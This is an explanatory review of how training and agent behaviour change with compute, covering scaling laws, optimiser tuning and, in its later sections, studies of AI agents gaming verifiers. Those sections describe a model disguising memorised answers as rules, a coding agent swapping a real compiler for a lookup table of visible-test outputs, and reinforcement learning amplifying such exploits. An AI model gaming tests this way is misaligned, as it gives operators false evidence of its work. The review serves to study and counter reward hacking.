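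Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied an extreme case, with only 200 million tokens of text and no limit on compute. They began with a standard recipe, including a weight decay of 0.1, a value many developers have copied from GPT-3. They measured the loss on new text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. As they added passes over the data, the loss of a model with 300 million parameters fell and then rose. Making the model larger also eventually raised the loss, which was higher with 1.4 billion parameters than with 600 million, even after they had tuned the learning rate and number of passes for each.

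This is a breakdown by the self-comparison, because the same recipe gave a worse model when it had more compute. Re-tuning repaired it. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the standard value. With these settings, the loss fell steadily with model size and closely followed

loss = 0.05/*N*^1.02 + 3.43,

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 3.60 for 300 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. No model of any size would get below 3.43.

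Kim and colleagues then used the extra compute to train several models separately and average their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the 3.43 limit for a single model. The estimated limit for a very large group was 3.34, and it fell to 3.27 when each member got more passes over the text and less weight decay than is best for a model used alone. Each member then overfits more, but the members may learn different things. The single-model settings still worked in a group, but not as well as the new ones.

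Strong weight decay can help or hurt, depending on whether the training text is repeated. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), a weight decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every compute budget when the model saw each text once. With repeated text, the stronger decay cut a measure of overfitting by about 70%. The best weight decay rose with the compute budget and with the scarcity of data.

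Developers often use formulas to decide how many times to repeat training data, and these formulas can hide the problem. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that earlier work found up to four passes over the same text almost as good as fresh text. Kim and colleagues point out that the formula from that work assumes more passes never raise the loss, and that its inventors excluded most of the overfit runs when fitting it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also found that the most widely used formula, derived from single-pass runs, fits poorly when data is scarce and compute is plentiful.

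### Two formulas for the best model size

That formula belongs to a family called scaling laws, which developers fit to small runs and use to plan large ones. One important use is deciding how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less text.

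In 2020, Kaplan and co-authors estimated that the best model size grows in proportion to *C*^0.88, where *C* is the compute budget. Their formula influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. In 2022, Hoffmann and co-authors put the exponent at about 0.5. With a hundred times the compute, the first formula recommends a model 58 times larger and only 1.7 times as much text, while the second recommends increasing both tenfold. Hoffmann and co-authors tested their formula by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

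In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) explained the disagreement by recreating the earlier set-up and correcting it one step at a time. The table shows their results on one of two datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Recreation of the 2020 set-up | 0.84 |
| Cost of the last layer included | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 |
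| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The first correction is to count the compute used by the layer that produces the model's predictions. Kaplan and co-authors left it out, which made little difference for large models but underestimated the compute used by the smallest by about 90%. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also attribute much of the gap to leaving out some parameters and fitting the formula to small models. They tried to explain Kaplan and co-authors' lower exponent of 0.73, which corrects for batches that were too large.

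The second correction concerns the learning-rate warm-up, which was too long for small runs. Kaplan and co-authors raised the learning rate gradually over the first 3,000 steps, or about 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. A model with 5 million parameters and a budget of 1.25 × 10^16 operations, the smallest in the recreation, gets about 420 million tokens, so its run would end roughly a quarter of the way through the warm-up. At small budgets, very small models therefore did better because they could train on enough text to get past the warm-up. This problem disappeared at larger budgets, so the best model size seemed to grow much faster with compute than it really did.

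The last correction was to tune three settings for each model size. One was the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. The original batches were so large that the small models trained for only a few hundred steps. The others were the learning rate and β₂, which controls how far back the optimiser looks when it judges the size of recent updates. (The optimiser is the procedure that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters.)

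Hoffmann and co-authors had blamed the learning-rate schedule, because the 2020 runs were too short to complete their planned decay. Porian and colleagues found that matching the decay to each run hardly changed the exponent, and that they could reach 0.50 without any decay. Decay still improved quality, and its benefit grew with compute. A better warm-up and tuned settings helped a lot in small runs but hardly at all in the largest ones. Small runs can therefore be misleading about which settings matter.

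Unlike the filters, these settings suited long runs and were wrong for short ones. The small runs merely performed worse than they could have, but the formula fitted to them failed at larger budgets. At Chinchilla's budget of about 6 × 10^23 operations, the 2020 formula gives about 3.8 trillion parameters, or 0.8 trillion with the batch-size correction. The models that developers sized with the formula still worked, but they were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

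### Short-horizon bias

Some researchers tune training settings with a program that tries a setting, trains a network with it, checks the loss and adjusts the setting. The program may need thousands of trials, so each one is usually much shorter than the training run it is meant to improve. Wu, Ren and colleagues showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) that short trials favour learning rates that are too low for long runs.

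A network's loss can resemble a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. Each update uses a random batch of examples, so the network bounces between the walls as it moves along the floor. A lower learning rate reduces the bouncing almost immediately but also slows progress along the floor.

Suppose the walls have a curvature of 1 and the floor 0.01, and compare a learning rate of 0.5 with one of 0.05. On the walls, the lower rate eventually cuts the variance from bouncing by a factor of 13, and most of this gain comes within 20 steps. By then, the higher rate has covered 10% of the distance along the floor and the lower rate 1%, so the lower rate loses little progress. But after 1,000 steps, the higher rate has covered over 99% of the distance and the lower rate only 39%. A long run should therefore start with the higher rate and lower it near the end, though this plan would never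 look best in a 20-step trial.

Wu and colleagues studied a version with 1,000 directions instead of two. After 250 steps, the loss was 63.9 with a schedule that always minimised the loss at the next step, 42.2 with the best fixed settings, and 4.3 with a schedule planned for all 250 steps. They proved that the bias vanishes in this model if the updates have no noise, or if all directions have the same curvature and noise.

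They also tuned schedules for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was over 1,000 times as high with the schedule tuned for 100 steps as with the one tuned for the full run. The difference in the number of mistakes was smaller. A schedule with this bias is outdated, because it makes slow progress in a long run but doesn't necessarily undo what the network has learned.

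### Learned optimisers on longer runs

A learned optimiser is a small neural network that updates another network's parameters. Researchers train it on many practice runs, so it can become biased towards quick gains even without an explicit learning rate. It can also break down, because an early error changes the starting point for every later update, and the errors can build up until the loss rises again.

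Longer practice runs do not fully solve the problem. VeLO, the best-known learned optimiser, took about 4,000 months of processor time to train, with practice runs of up to 200,000 steps, but it failed on models with more than 600 million parameters. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes an optimiser that obtained better results after 4.5 hours of training on a single processor. Its practice runs used tiny image networks and lasted at most 2,000 steps, yet it worked for 50,000 steps on a much larger image model and also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model without becoming unstable.

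Part of the explanation is that Celo2 learns only the direction of each update, which it then rescales to a standard size. The user still sets the learning rate and its schedule, the part of the recipe most sensitive to the length of the run. An earlier version that also learned its own schedule failed on large tasks.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, changed the practice runs used to train the optimiser. Normally, every practice run starts with an untrained network, so the optimiser is trained on far more early steps than late ones. Their method starts 80% of practice runs from a saved state, taken where an earlier run reached its lowest loss. This alone made training unstable, because the optimiser was given difficult late stages before it could handle easy ones. They therefore had it imitate a hand-designed optimiser at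 first and gradually reduced the guidance.

With both changes, a simple learned optimiser trained an image model to 75.2% accuracy in 50,000 steps, compared with 32.1% without them and 74.0% for AdamW, a standard hand-designed optimiser. In a separate test on a small language model, guidance alone brought a large improvement, and restarts added an advantage that grew later in training. Celo2, which already handled long runs well, gained only about half a percentage point on the image model. On a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the hand-designed optimiser Muon still had the lowest loss, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers adapt less well to different model sizes.

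### Rules for transferring settings

Developers can sometimes predict how a setting should change with scale instead of tuning it again. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) found that the best peak learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training steps. A run four times as long at the same batch size should therefore use about half the peak learning rate.

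The best learning-rate schedule also changes shape with the length of the run. In a search of 4,842 schedules for the best one at each of five run lengths, the best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one. This is because a short run has to lower its learning rate at a point where a long run should keep it high.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues combined rules for adjusting training settings to model size, batch size and run length. They tuned a 50-million-parameter model and applied the adjusted settings, without further tuning, to runs with about 600 times the compute. The transfer worked, but the benefit of careful tuning shrank. On the small model, giving each type of layer its own settings helped as much as doing 2.3 times as much training with shared settings. At the larger scale, that figure fell to 1.32. They don't know whether the rules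 are slightly wrong or large models gain less from such tuning. They tested only one type of model, one dataset and the cosine schedule.

The same uncertainty affects claims about new optimisers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimisers. The best ones trained 100-million-parameter models 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but 1.2-billion-parameter models only 1.1 times as fast, so a developer relying on the small runs would have overestimated the speedup on the larger ones.

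*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) suggests that poorly scaled settings can cause much of the decline in an optimiser's advantage as models grow. With suitable rules for the learning rate and weight decay, Muon and two similar optimisers kept their advantage from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With a simpler rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup fell below 1.1 times at the largest size. Muon still worked, but its settings no longer suited the larger model. By contrast, in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Sophia and several methods that use only the sign of each update failed to converge on larger models unless their learning rates were carefully re-tuned.

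## Do agents exploit their tests more when given more compute?

In several experiments, agents exploited their tests more when they had more compute, but their work did not always get worse. With more reasoning at run time, they could produce both more shortcuts and more genuine solutions. Training against a flawed verifier is riskier because it can make an occasional exploit routine, and in some experiments correct answers then almost disappeared.

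### Reasoning effort and shortcuts

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,000 puzzles about toy trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "eastbound trains have a red car."

The verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks the resulting labels. A model can therefore pass without finding any pattern if it just lists the answers: train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east and so on. Some answers disguised such a list as a rule that a train goes east if it includes one of several individually named cars.

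Helff and colleagues exposed these answers by renaming all the trains and cars and checking each answer again. Colours and other properties kept their names, so a genuine rule still worked, but a list of trains used names that no longer existed. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the renamed one.

The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, at three levels of reasoning effort. The last two columns cover the 250 hardest puzzles.

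| Effort | Tokens per puzzle | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hard puzzles solved with a genuine rule | Hard puzzles passed with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,200 | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| Medium | 4,900 | 32 | 23% | 7% |
| High | 13,100 | 84 | 44% | 24% |

The model found more than five times as many genuine rules for the hard puzzles at high effort as at low effort, so it improved by the self-comparison. But an operator who relied on the original verifier would have seen its success rate rise from 8% to 68%, even though about a third of the accepted answers at high effort were shortcuts.

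The model gave only one answer per puzzle and got no feedback from the verifier, so it didn't find the shortcuts by trial and error, as a best-of-N search might. Helff and colleagues suggest it used them when it couldn't find a rule, and that longer reasoning gave it more opportunity to do so. They suspect RLVR taught the habit. None of the models without RLVR took shortcuts, although Helff and colleagues had to guess how OpenAI had trained its models. The evidence from OLMo, a family of open models, is more direct. OLMo-3 32B took no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained with RLVR for longer, took 13.

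The number of shortcuts varied more between models than with reasoning effort. GPT-5 took 4 shortcuts. The much smaller GPT-5-nano took 368, while using less than half as many tokens as GPT-5-mini did at high effort. All these results come from one kind of puzzle, so they don't show how common such shortcuts are in other tasks.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) also suggests that the effect varies between models. In Llama and Falcon models with some reward hacking in their training data, step-by-step reasoning strengthened internal signals associated with hacking. In Qwen models, it strengthened these signals less or weakened them. The signals are only indirect evidence, because a stronger signal may not lead to a hacked answer.

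### Longer searches against visible tests

Unlike the models in the train puzzles, coding agents often get feedback from their verifier. They write a program, run its tests, revise it and test it again. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this process with 30 programming tasks. The smallest, a parser for a common data format, takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest, the core of an operating system, takes about 110,000.

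Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests, which the agent can run as often as it likes, mostly check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features, as a real user would. For a database, one visible test might check whether a program can join two tables and another whether it can group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The gap is the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes.

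Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) in a loop, usually with a time limit of ten minutes per step. They compared three search strategies:

- Linear revises one program repeatedly and returns the last version.
- Autoresearch also revises one program, but keeps the version with the highest visible score.
- AIDE builds a tree of versions and continues from the most promising one. Three of the four people who wrote *SpecBench* also helped to create it.

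The gap did not close as agents took more steps. OpenCode had the largest typical gap for most of the search, while the gaps of Codex and Claude Code started smaller and grew in later steps. The worst gaps stayed large with all three strategies and often grew. With Autoresearch, the typical gap changed little but stayed above zero.

The gap can grow even if the programs improve, as long as the hidden score rises by less than the visible one. But one run did end with a much worse program. Codex, using AIDE, had to write a compiler, which translates programs in the language C into instructions for a processor. It first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" only looked up outputs in this table,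 so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE keeps the version with the highest visible score so far, so it selected this program and discarded the partly working compiler.

An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, measured the effect of the budget more directly. Agents had to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. The proxy score was each program's speed on its own, while the true goal was to train a whole AI model faster with it. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a better proxy score was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with faster training. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points.

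Not all of those 57.8 points represent cheating, since a genuine speedup of a small program may make no measurable difference to a model that spends most of its time on other calculations. Still, the longer search produced many apparent gains that didn't carry over to the real task.

Asking the agents to check their own work did not reliably reduce exploitation. The researchers showed the agent its history and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. When they asked with a 15% probability at each step, the share of tasks with only an apparent gain fell from 78.5% to 61.5%, but probabilities of 10% and 20% brought no improvement. Asking after each jump in the proxy score lowered the share to 59.1% on the same benchmark but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

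### Cheating or unfinished work?

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, because the hidden tests require nothing beyond the specification. That definition seems too broad. They inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. More often, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the parts did not work together. One database had real features but was unfinished. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table.

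Hidden tests that combine features are also harder to pass. Suppose each feature works in every visible test but in only 90% of other situations. A hidden test that needs four features then passes about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), which leaves a 34-point gap between visible and hidden pass rates even if the agent never cheats.

Claude's C Compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests in *SpecBench* but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, even though it could not have exploited the visible tests. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler under human supervision, using a different collection of tests. Those tests checked only valid programs, and almost all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have reported an error.

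The gap also tends to grow with the size of the task. The abstract of *SpecBench* reports an increase of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, and the body reports 27 for the 90th percentile of the gap. The relationship is loose, with an R² of 0.21, and code size is a property of the task rather than the compute budget. Larger programs have more parts that must work together, so a small set of visible tests is more likely to miss both honest mistakes and exploits.

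An operator should respond differently to a gap caused by cheating than to one caused by unfinished work. An agent with more time might connect the parts of an unfinished database, especially if new tests show where they fail. A lookup table already scores almost perfectly, so an agent given more time with the same tests has little reason to replace it.

### Stronger models and fuller tests

Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results in stronger models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Weak and strong models passed nearly the same share of visible tests, but the stronger ones passed more hidden tests. GPT-5 also took few shortcuts in the train puzzles, which fits this pattern. More compute may therefore reduce shortcuts when developers use it to build a better model, but increase them when developers use it to search longer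 with the same model.

However, strong agents still had this problem. Claude Code had gaps of about 43 to 48 points with all three search strategies, even though its visible scores were almost identical.

Adding visible tests for combinations of features had mixed results. On the database task, it cut the gap from 35 points to 9, probably because the agent could see which combinations failed. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Better tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but has had no reason to.

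Agents of similar strength can also respond differently to the same incentive. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two leading agents worked unsupervised in identical loops on recordings of Quran recitation. In every run, one agent kept its solution general even when that lowered its score, while the other memorised the data used to score it. A longer search is therefore riskier with some agents than with others, and comparing them only by final score would favour the one that memorised.

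### Training can turn an exploit into a habit

An exploit that earns reward during training can spread to many later answers because training changes the model, whereas a lookup table affects only one program. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied this risk in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* in 2022, before RLVR became common. When they made agents in simulated environments more capable, for example by using larger networks or longer training, the agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability and true reward dropped sharply, so tests on weaker agents gave little warning.

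*Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports a particularly clear decline in a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a given table, producing a twelve-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning but the correct last two digits, so copying the hint earned the full reward.

The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, using five random seeds. On average, the share of answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both changes occurred in all five runs.

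The result shows how fast training can amplify an exploit but not how often this happens, because the researchers put the exploit in every prompt and taught the model to use it. Their theory helps to explain when correctness falls. If *p* is the share of answers that the verifier accepts and *q* is the hacked share of those answers, then

correctness = *p*(1 − *q*).

Over a short stretch of training, correctness therefore changes by approximately

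(1 − *q*) × (change in *p*) − *p* × (change in *q*).

The first term is the gain from more accepted answers, and the second is the loss from a growing hacked share. Early in training, the gain can outweigh the loss. Once the verifier accepts nearly everything, *p* can hardly rise, so further growth in *q* lowers correctness. Hacks also contribute to the reward signal in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so hacking can grow faster as that share rises.

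In a simpler simulation, the change in correctness depended on what share of accepted answers were hacks at the start. At 10%, correctness rose throughout the recorded training. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell from the beginning. A developer who stopped a test run early could therefore mistake the 30% case for the 10% case.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A verifier's error rate does little to predict how much harm its errors will do in training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that whether a model can learn to trigger the errors matters more than how often they occur. In one of these studies, a model's mathematics score rose from about 5% to 72% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, and to 76% when all rewards were correct. The errors were random, so the model had no pattern to exploit.

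Another study rewarded wrong answers that contained a particular word. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the faulty reward. When wrong answers had to open with "Certainly" to earn the reward, accuracy levelled off at about 64%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Accidental errors can be just as harmful. In one case, a language model that judged answers tended to reward phrases that usually introduce careful reasoning. After another model was trained with this judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". But in a study of programming tests that accepted some wrong programs, the errors inflated the training reward by about 8 points and hardly changed accuracy on new problems.

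A verifier's measured error rate can also become outdated as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that, without access to the right answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Most published error rates come from a fixed set of answers, so a verifier that looked reliable before training may be much less reliable on the trained model's answers. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet measured this change directly during reinforcement learning.

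Compute per training step also affects how soon hacking becomes common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded when at least half of a model's attempts first became hacks. This happened after fewer steps when the model made more attempts per problem, so a number of training steps that was safe with 16 attempts per problem may not be safe with 64. The finding doesn't show that hacking took over at a smaller total compute budget, because each step with more attempts takes more compute.

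Deng and colleagues also found that the initial hacking rate poorly predicted when hacking would take over. The learning rate and the order of the problems affected hacking too. For instance, starting with easy problems and moving to harder ones made it worse. Results also varied between runs of the same training recipe.

### What better verifiers can and cannot fix

Developers can't detect these problems from the training record alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the prompts, answers and verdicts follow the same pattern whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. Developers need another source of information about correctness, such as a better verifier.

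Helff and colleagues tested one on their train puzzles by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, the first with the original verifier and the second with the verifier that renamed the trains and cars. With the original verifier, the training reward and the reward for genuine rules rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept rising while the genuine reward levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart (the maximum reward was 10). With the renaming verifier, the two rewards stayed almost equal throughout.

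The renaming check removed the incentive for this shortcut, since lists no longer earned a reward. It worked so well because Helff and colleagues knew exactly what separated a rule from a list. With the original verifier, genuine performance plateaued but did not decline. The experiment had only one run per verifier.

Arunkumar and colleagues used a task where a program could calculate the true reward exactly. A verifier that accepted too much led to a lower true reward than exact checking in every repeated run, and a second verifier with a different flaw led to an even lower one. These results show how much the flawed verifiers reduced the true reward relative to exact checking, but not whether the models became worse than before training.

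Most questions have no exact check. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. The reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether an answer mentions a particular symptom. Another language model, the verifier, judged which criteria the answer met. They compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria, and the stronger one agreed on 92%.

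On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement up to that peak. The model trained with the strong verifier kept improving and finished at 0.316. The weak verifier's own scores gave no sign that training should have stopped at step 200.

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at the criteria on which the model had gained credit since the previous checkpoint. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the three panel members unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early on and 65% by the end. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak verifier had been wrong about only 17% of criteria before training, but training favoured answers that exploited its mistakes. The weak verifier often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion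 or merely mentioned the right topic. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited it just as much.

Even the strong verifier could only apply the rubric it was given. After the medical run, panel members preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness.

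About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% for avoiding errors or other faults. Long answers full of claims therefore scored well. HealthBench's rubrics also mostly reward what an answer includes, so the steady rise with the strong verifier may partly reflect the same flaw. Overall quality still fell less with the strong verifier than with the weak one, by about 1 point instead of 2.3. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination of verifier and subject only once, and all their judges were language models.

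### Spending strong checks where cheating pays most

A reliable verifier may be impractical to run on every answer. In the digit task from *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, checking every accepted answer and training against the hacks this revealed produced 97.2% correct answers. Checking only a random quarter of the accepted answers still produced 95.2%.

Random checks are not always enough. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way to use a small number of strong checks. Their main experiment used programming problems with a serious loophole that let a model pass by supplying its own tests. They started with a model that already hacked in 24% of its attempts and trained it for another 40 steps.

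Their method depends on the advantages that GRPO calculates by comparing attempts at the same problem. In a group of 16 where *k* attempts pass and the rest earn the same lower reward, each passing attempt has an advantage of

√(15(16 − *k*) / (16*k*)).

This is 3.75 if one attempt passes, 0.97 if eight pass and 0.25 if fifteen pass. An undetected hack therefore gets the strongest reinforcement when few other attempts pass. Li and colleagues checked the groups with the fewest passes first and stopped once they had checked about a third of all passing attempts.

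Li and colleagues also had to choose a penalty for the hacks they caught. A passing program received a reward of 3.5 and an ordinary failure received 0.5. If all the passing attempts in a group are caught hacks and each also receives 0.5, every attempt has the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. They gave caught hacks −2.5, which is as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it. This reverses the advantages in such a group, so training discourages the hack.

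| Which passing attempts were checked | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Random single attempts | 46–56% |
| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% |
| Whole groups with the fewest passes first | near 0% |

The ranges cover three training runs. All the methods with checks used the same penalty and budget rule. The targeted method used about half as many checks as the random ones, because the number of passing attempts fell as the hacks disappeared. The penalty mattered as much as the order of checking. In a version that checked eight groups per step, starting with those that had the fewest passes, 46% of late attempts were still hacks when caught hacks earned 0.5, but almost none were when caught hacks earned −2.5.

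Less hacking did not detectably improve accuracy on new programming problems. About half of the answers from the model trained with random group checks were hacks, yet it solved about as many problems correctly as the model trained with targeted checks. Most of the hacks probably replaced programs that would have failed anyway. In a second task, combining numbers to reach a target, targeted checks improved accuracy on new problems by 5.3 points over random group checks in a single run. This accuracy was within about 2 points of that achieved by checking every passing attempt, with 28% as many checks.

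On the programming problems, targeted checks of 20% of passing attempts stopped the hacking, but with checks of only 10%, hacks still made up 40% to 45% of late attempts. At 10%, the penalties could not outweigh the rewards for hacks that went unchecked. Li and colleagues tested only models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and did not test whether hacking returns with longer training. They also assumed that the strong verifier was reliable. If it has faults that the model can learn to trigger, more training could teach the model to exploit those instead.

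## How can a system be tested and prepared before it gets more compute?

An operator can test a system at several compute budgets, up to the largest it is likely to get, and compare it with one tuned for the larger budgets. Developers can also train a system to handle a range of budgets. Neither approach gives much assurance about budgets far beyond those used in testing or training, and alignment researchers disagree about how much that matters.

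### How much growth should a system survive?

Garrabrant distinguishes three kinds of robustness to scale. One is robustness to scaling up, which a design has if its safety does not depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. One way to check this is to imagine the AI fully maximising whatever it optimises for. A restriction that works only because the AI has not yet found a way around it would fail.

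A design is robust to scaling down if it does not depend on the AI being powerful enough, or at least fails gracefully when it isn't. Garrabrant's example is an AI that predicts people's judgements and acts only in ways the predicted people would approve of. Perfect predictions would constrain it, but errors could compound as it combines many predictions, until it pursues a seemingly random goal.

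Robustness to relative scale means that a design still works if some of its parts become much more powerful than others. If one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems, strengthening only the first may produce plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, adamShimi doubted that this kind of robustness is as fundamental as the other kinds, since parts trained in the same way should usually have similar power. But a larger inference budget often strengthens only one part, as in best-of-N, where it strengthens the search but not the scorer.

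*Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, applies the idea to safety methods as well as to the AI. Researchers should ask whether a method that would work when done perfectly would still work when done merely well. For example, a complete understanding of a model's inner workings would reveal every dangerous plan, but a very good understanding might miss a critical one. Similarly, a search that is safe with an exact verifier may not be safe with a nearly exact one.

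Garrabrant worries about any alignment proposal that lacks strong robustness, because capabilities may rise so quickly that developers soon build scaled-up versions of the system. But Garrabrant concedes that strong robustness is very hard to achieve, so people may have to rely on weaker systems and avoid pushing them too far.

Some alignment researchers argue that a method only needs to work for the next few multiples of compute, long enough for developers to build and test its successor. A method that tolerates a hundredfold increase would be enough if developers could always find another that tolerates the next hundredfold increase. One reason to favour this view is that developers can run experiments at nearby scales, whereas arguments about unlimited capability are hard to get right. The main objection is that developers must know how capable the new system is. If it can do more than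 its test scores suggest, safeguards designed for a modest increase in capability will have to handle a large one.

Others want safety methods that improve with more compute. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, and a longer debate should make the verdict more trustworthy. Protection would then grow along with the system, but it has to grow fast enough and actually make the system safer. Optimising against a reward model is also meant to use compute to improve a model's behaviour, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments true quality eventually fell as optimisation continued.

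When an operator controls the compute budget of a finished system, the practical standard is that the system still behaves well at the next few multiples of its current budget, because tests can cover that whole range. This standard is less suitable when other people control the budget, for instance when a developer publishes a model's weights and anyone can run the model for as long as they like.

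### A test at several budgets

Suppose a company has a coding agent tuned for 1 million tokens per task. The company should first choose the largest budget it is likely to allow, taking into account falling prices and longer tasks. According to *More compute, more capability*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, the tokens an agent needs for software and cybersecurity tasks grow with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. If the company plans to assign longer tasks, it should therefore expect much larger budgets.

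If the company settles on 16 million tokens, it can test the agent at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million. Doubling is a sensible spacing because AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate in its cybersecurity tests. If the agent doesn't know its budget, the company can run it once with 16 million tokens and save its work at each smaller amount. An agent that plans around its budget needs a separate run at each budget.

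For the rival comparison, the company also needs an agent tuned for the larger budget. In the table below, which uses invented data, agent A is the original and agent B is the same agent re-tuned for 16 million tokens. Both attempt the same 200 tasks and can run the visible tests while they work. The company uses the hidden tests only to score the finished programs.

| Tokens per task | A, visible tests | B, visible tests | A, hidden tests | B, hidden tests |
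|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 62% | 50% | 58% | 48% |
| 2 million | 70% | 60% | 63% | 57% |
| 4 million | 77% | 69% | 65% | 65% |
| 8 million | 84% | 76% | 64% | 71% |
| 16 million | 90% | 82% | 60% | 75% |

On the hidden tests, A leads by 10 points at its tuning budget and trails by 15 at sixteen times that budget. A leads at every budget on the visible tests, which the agents had optimised against, so a company relying on those would choose the wrong agent for the larger budget. The final comparison has to use tests that neither agent used during its search or training. Even these tests gradually become another proxy if the company keeps using their scores to choose new versions.

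Testing at intermediate budgets matters too, because a company that tested A only at 1 and 16 million tokens would see A's hidden score rise from 58% to 60% and miss the peak of 65% in between. With 200 tasks, however, the drop from that peak to 60% could easily be due to chance. The company would need about 1,500 tasks at each budget for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, or fewer if it compared the results task by task.

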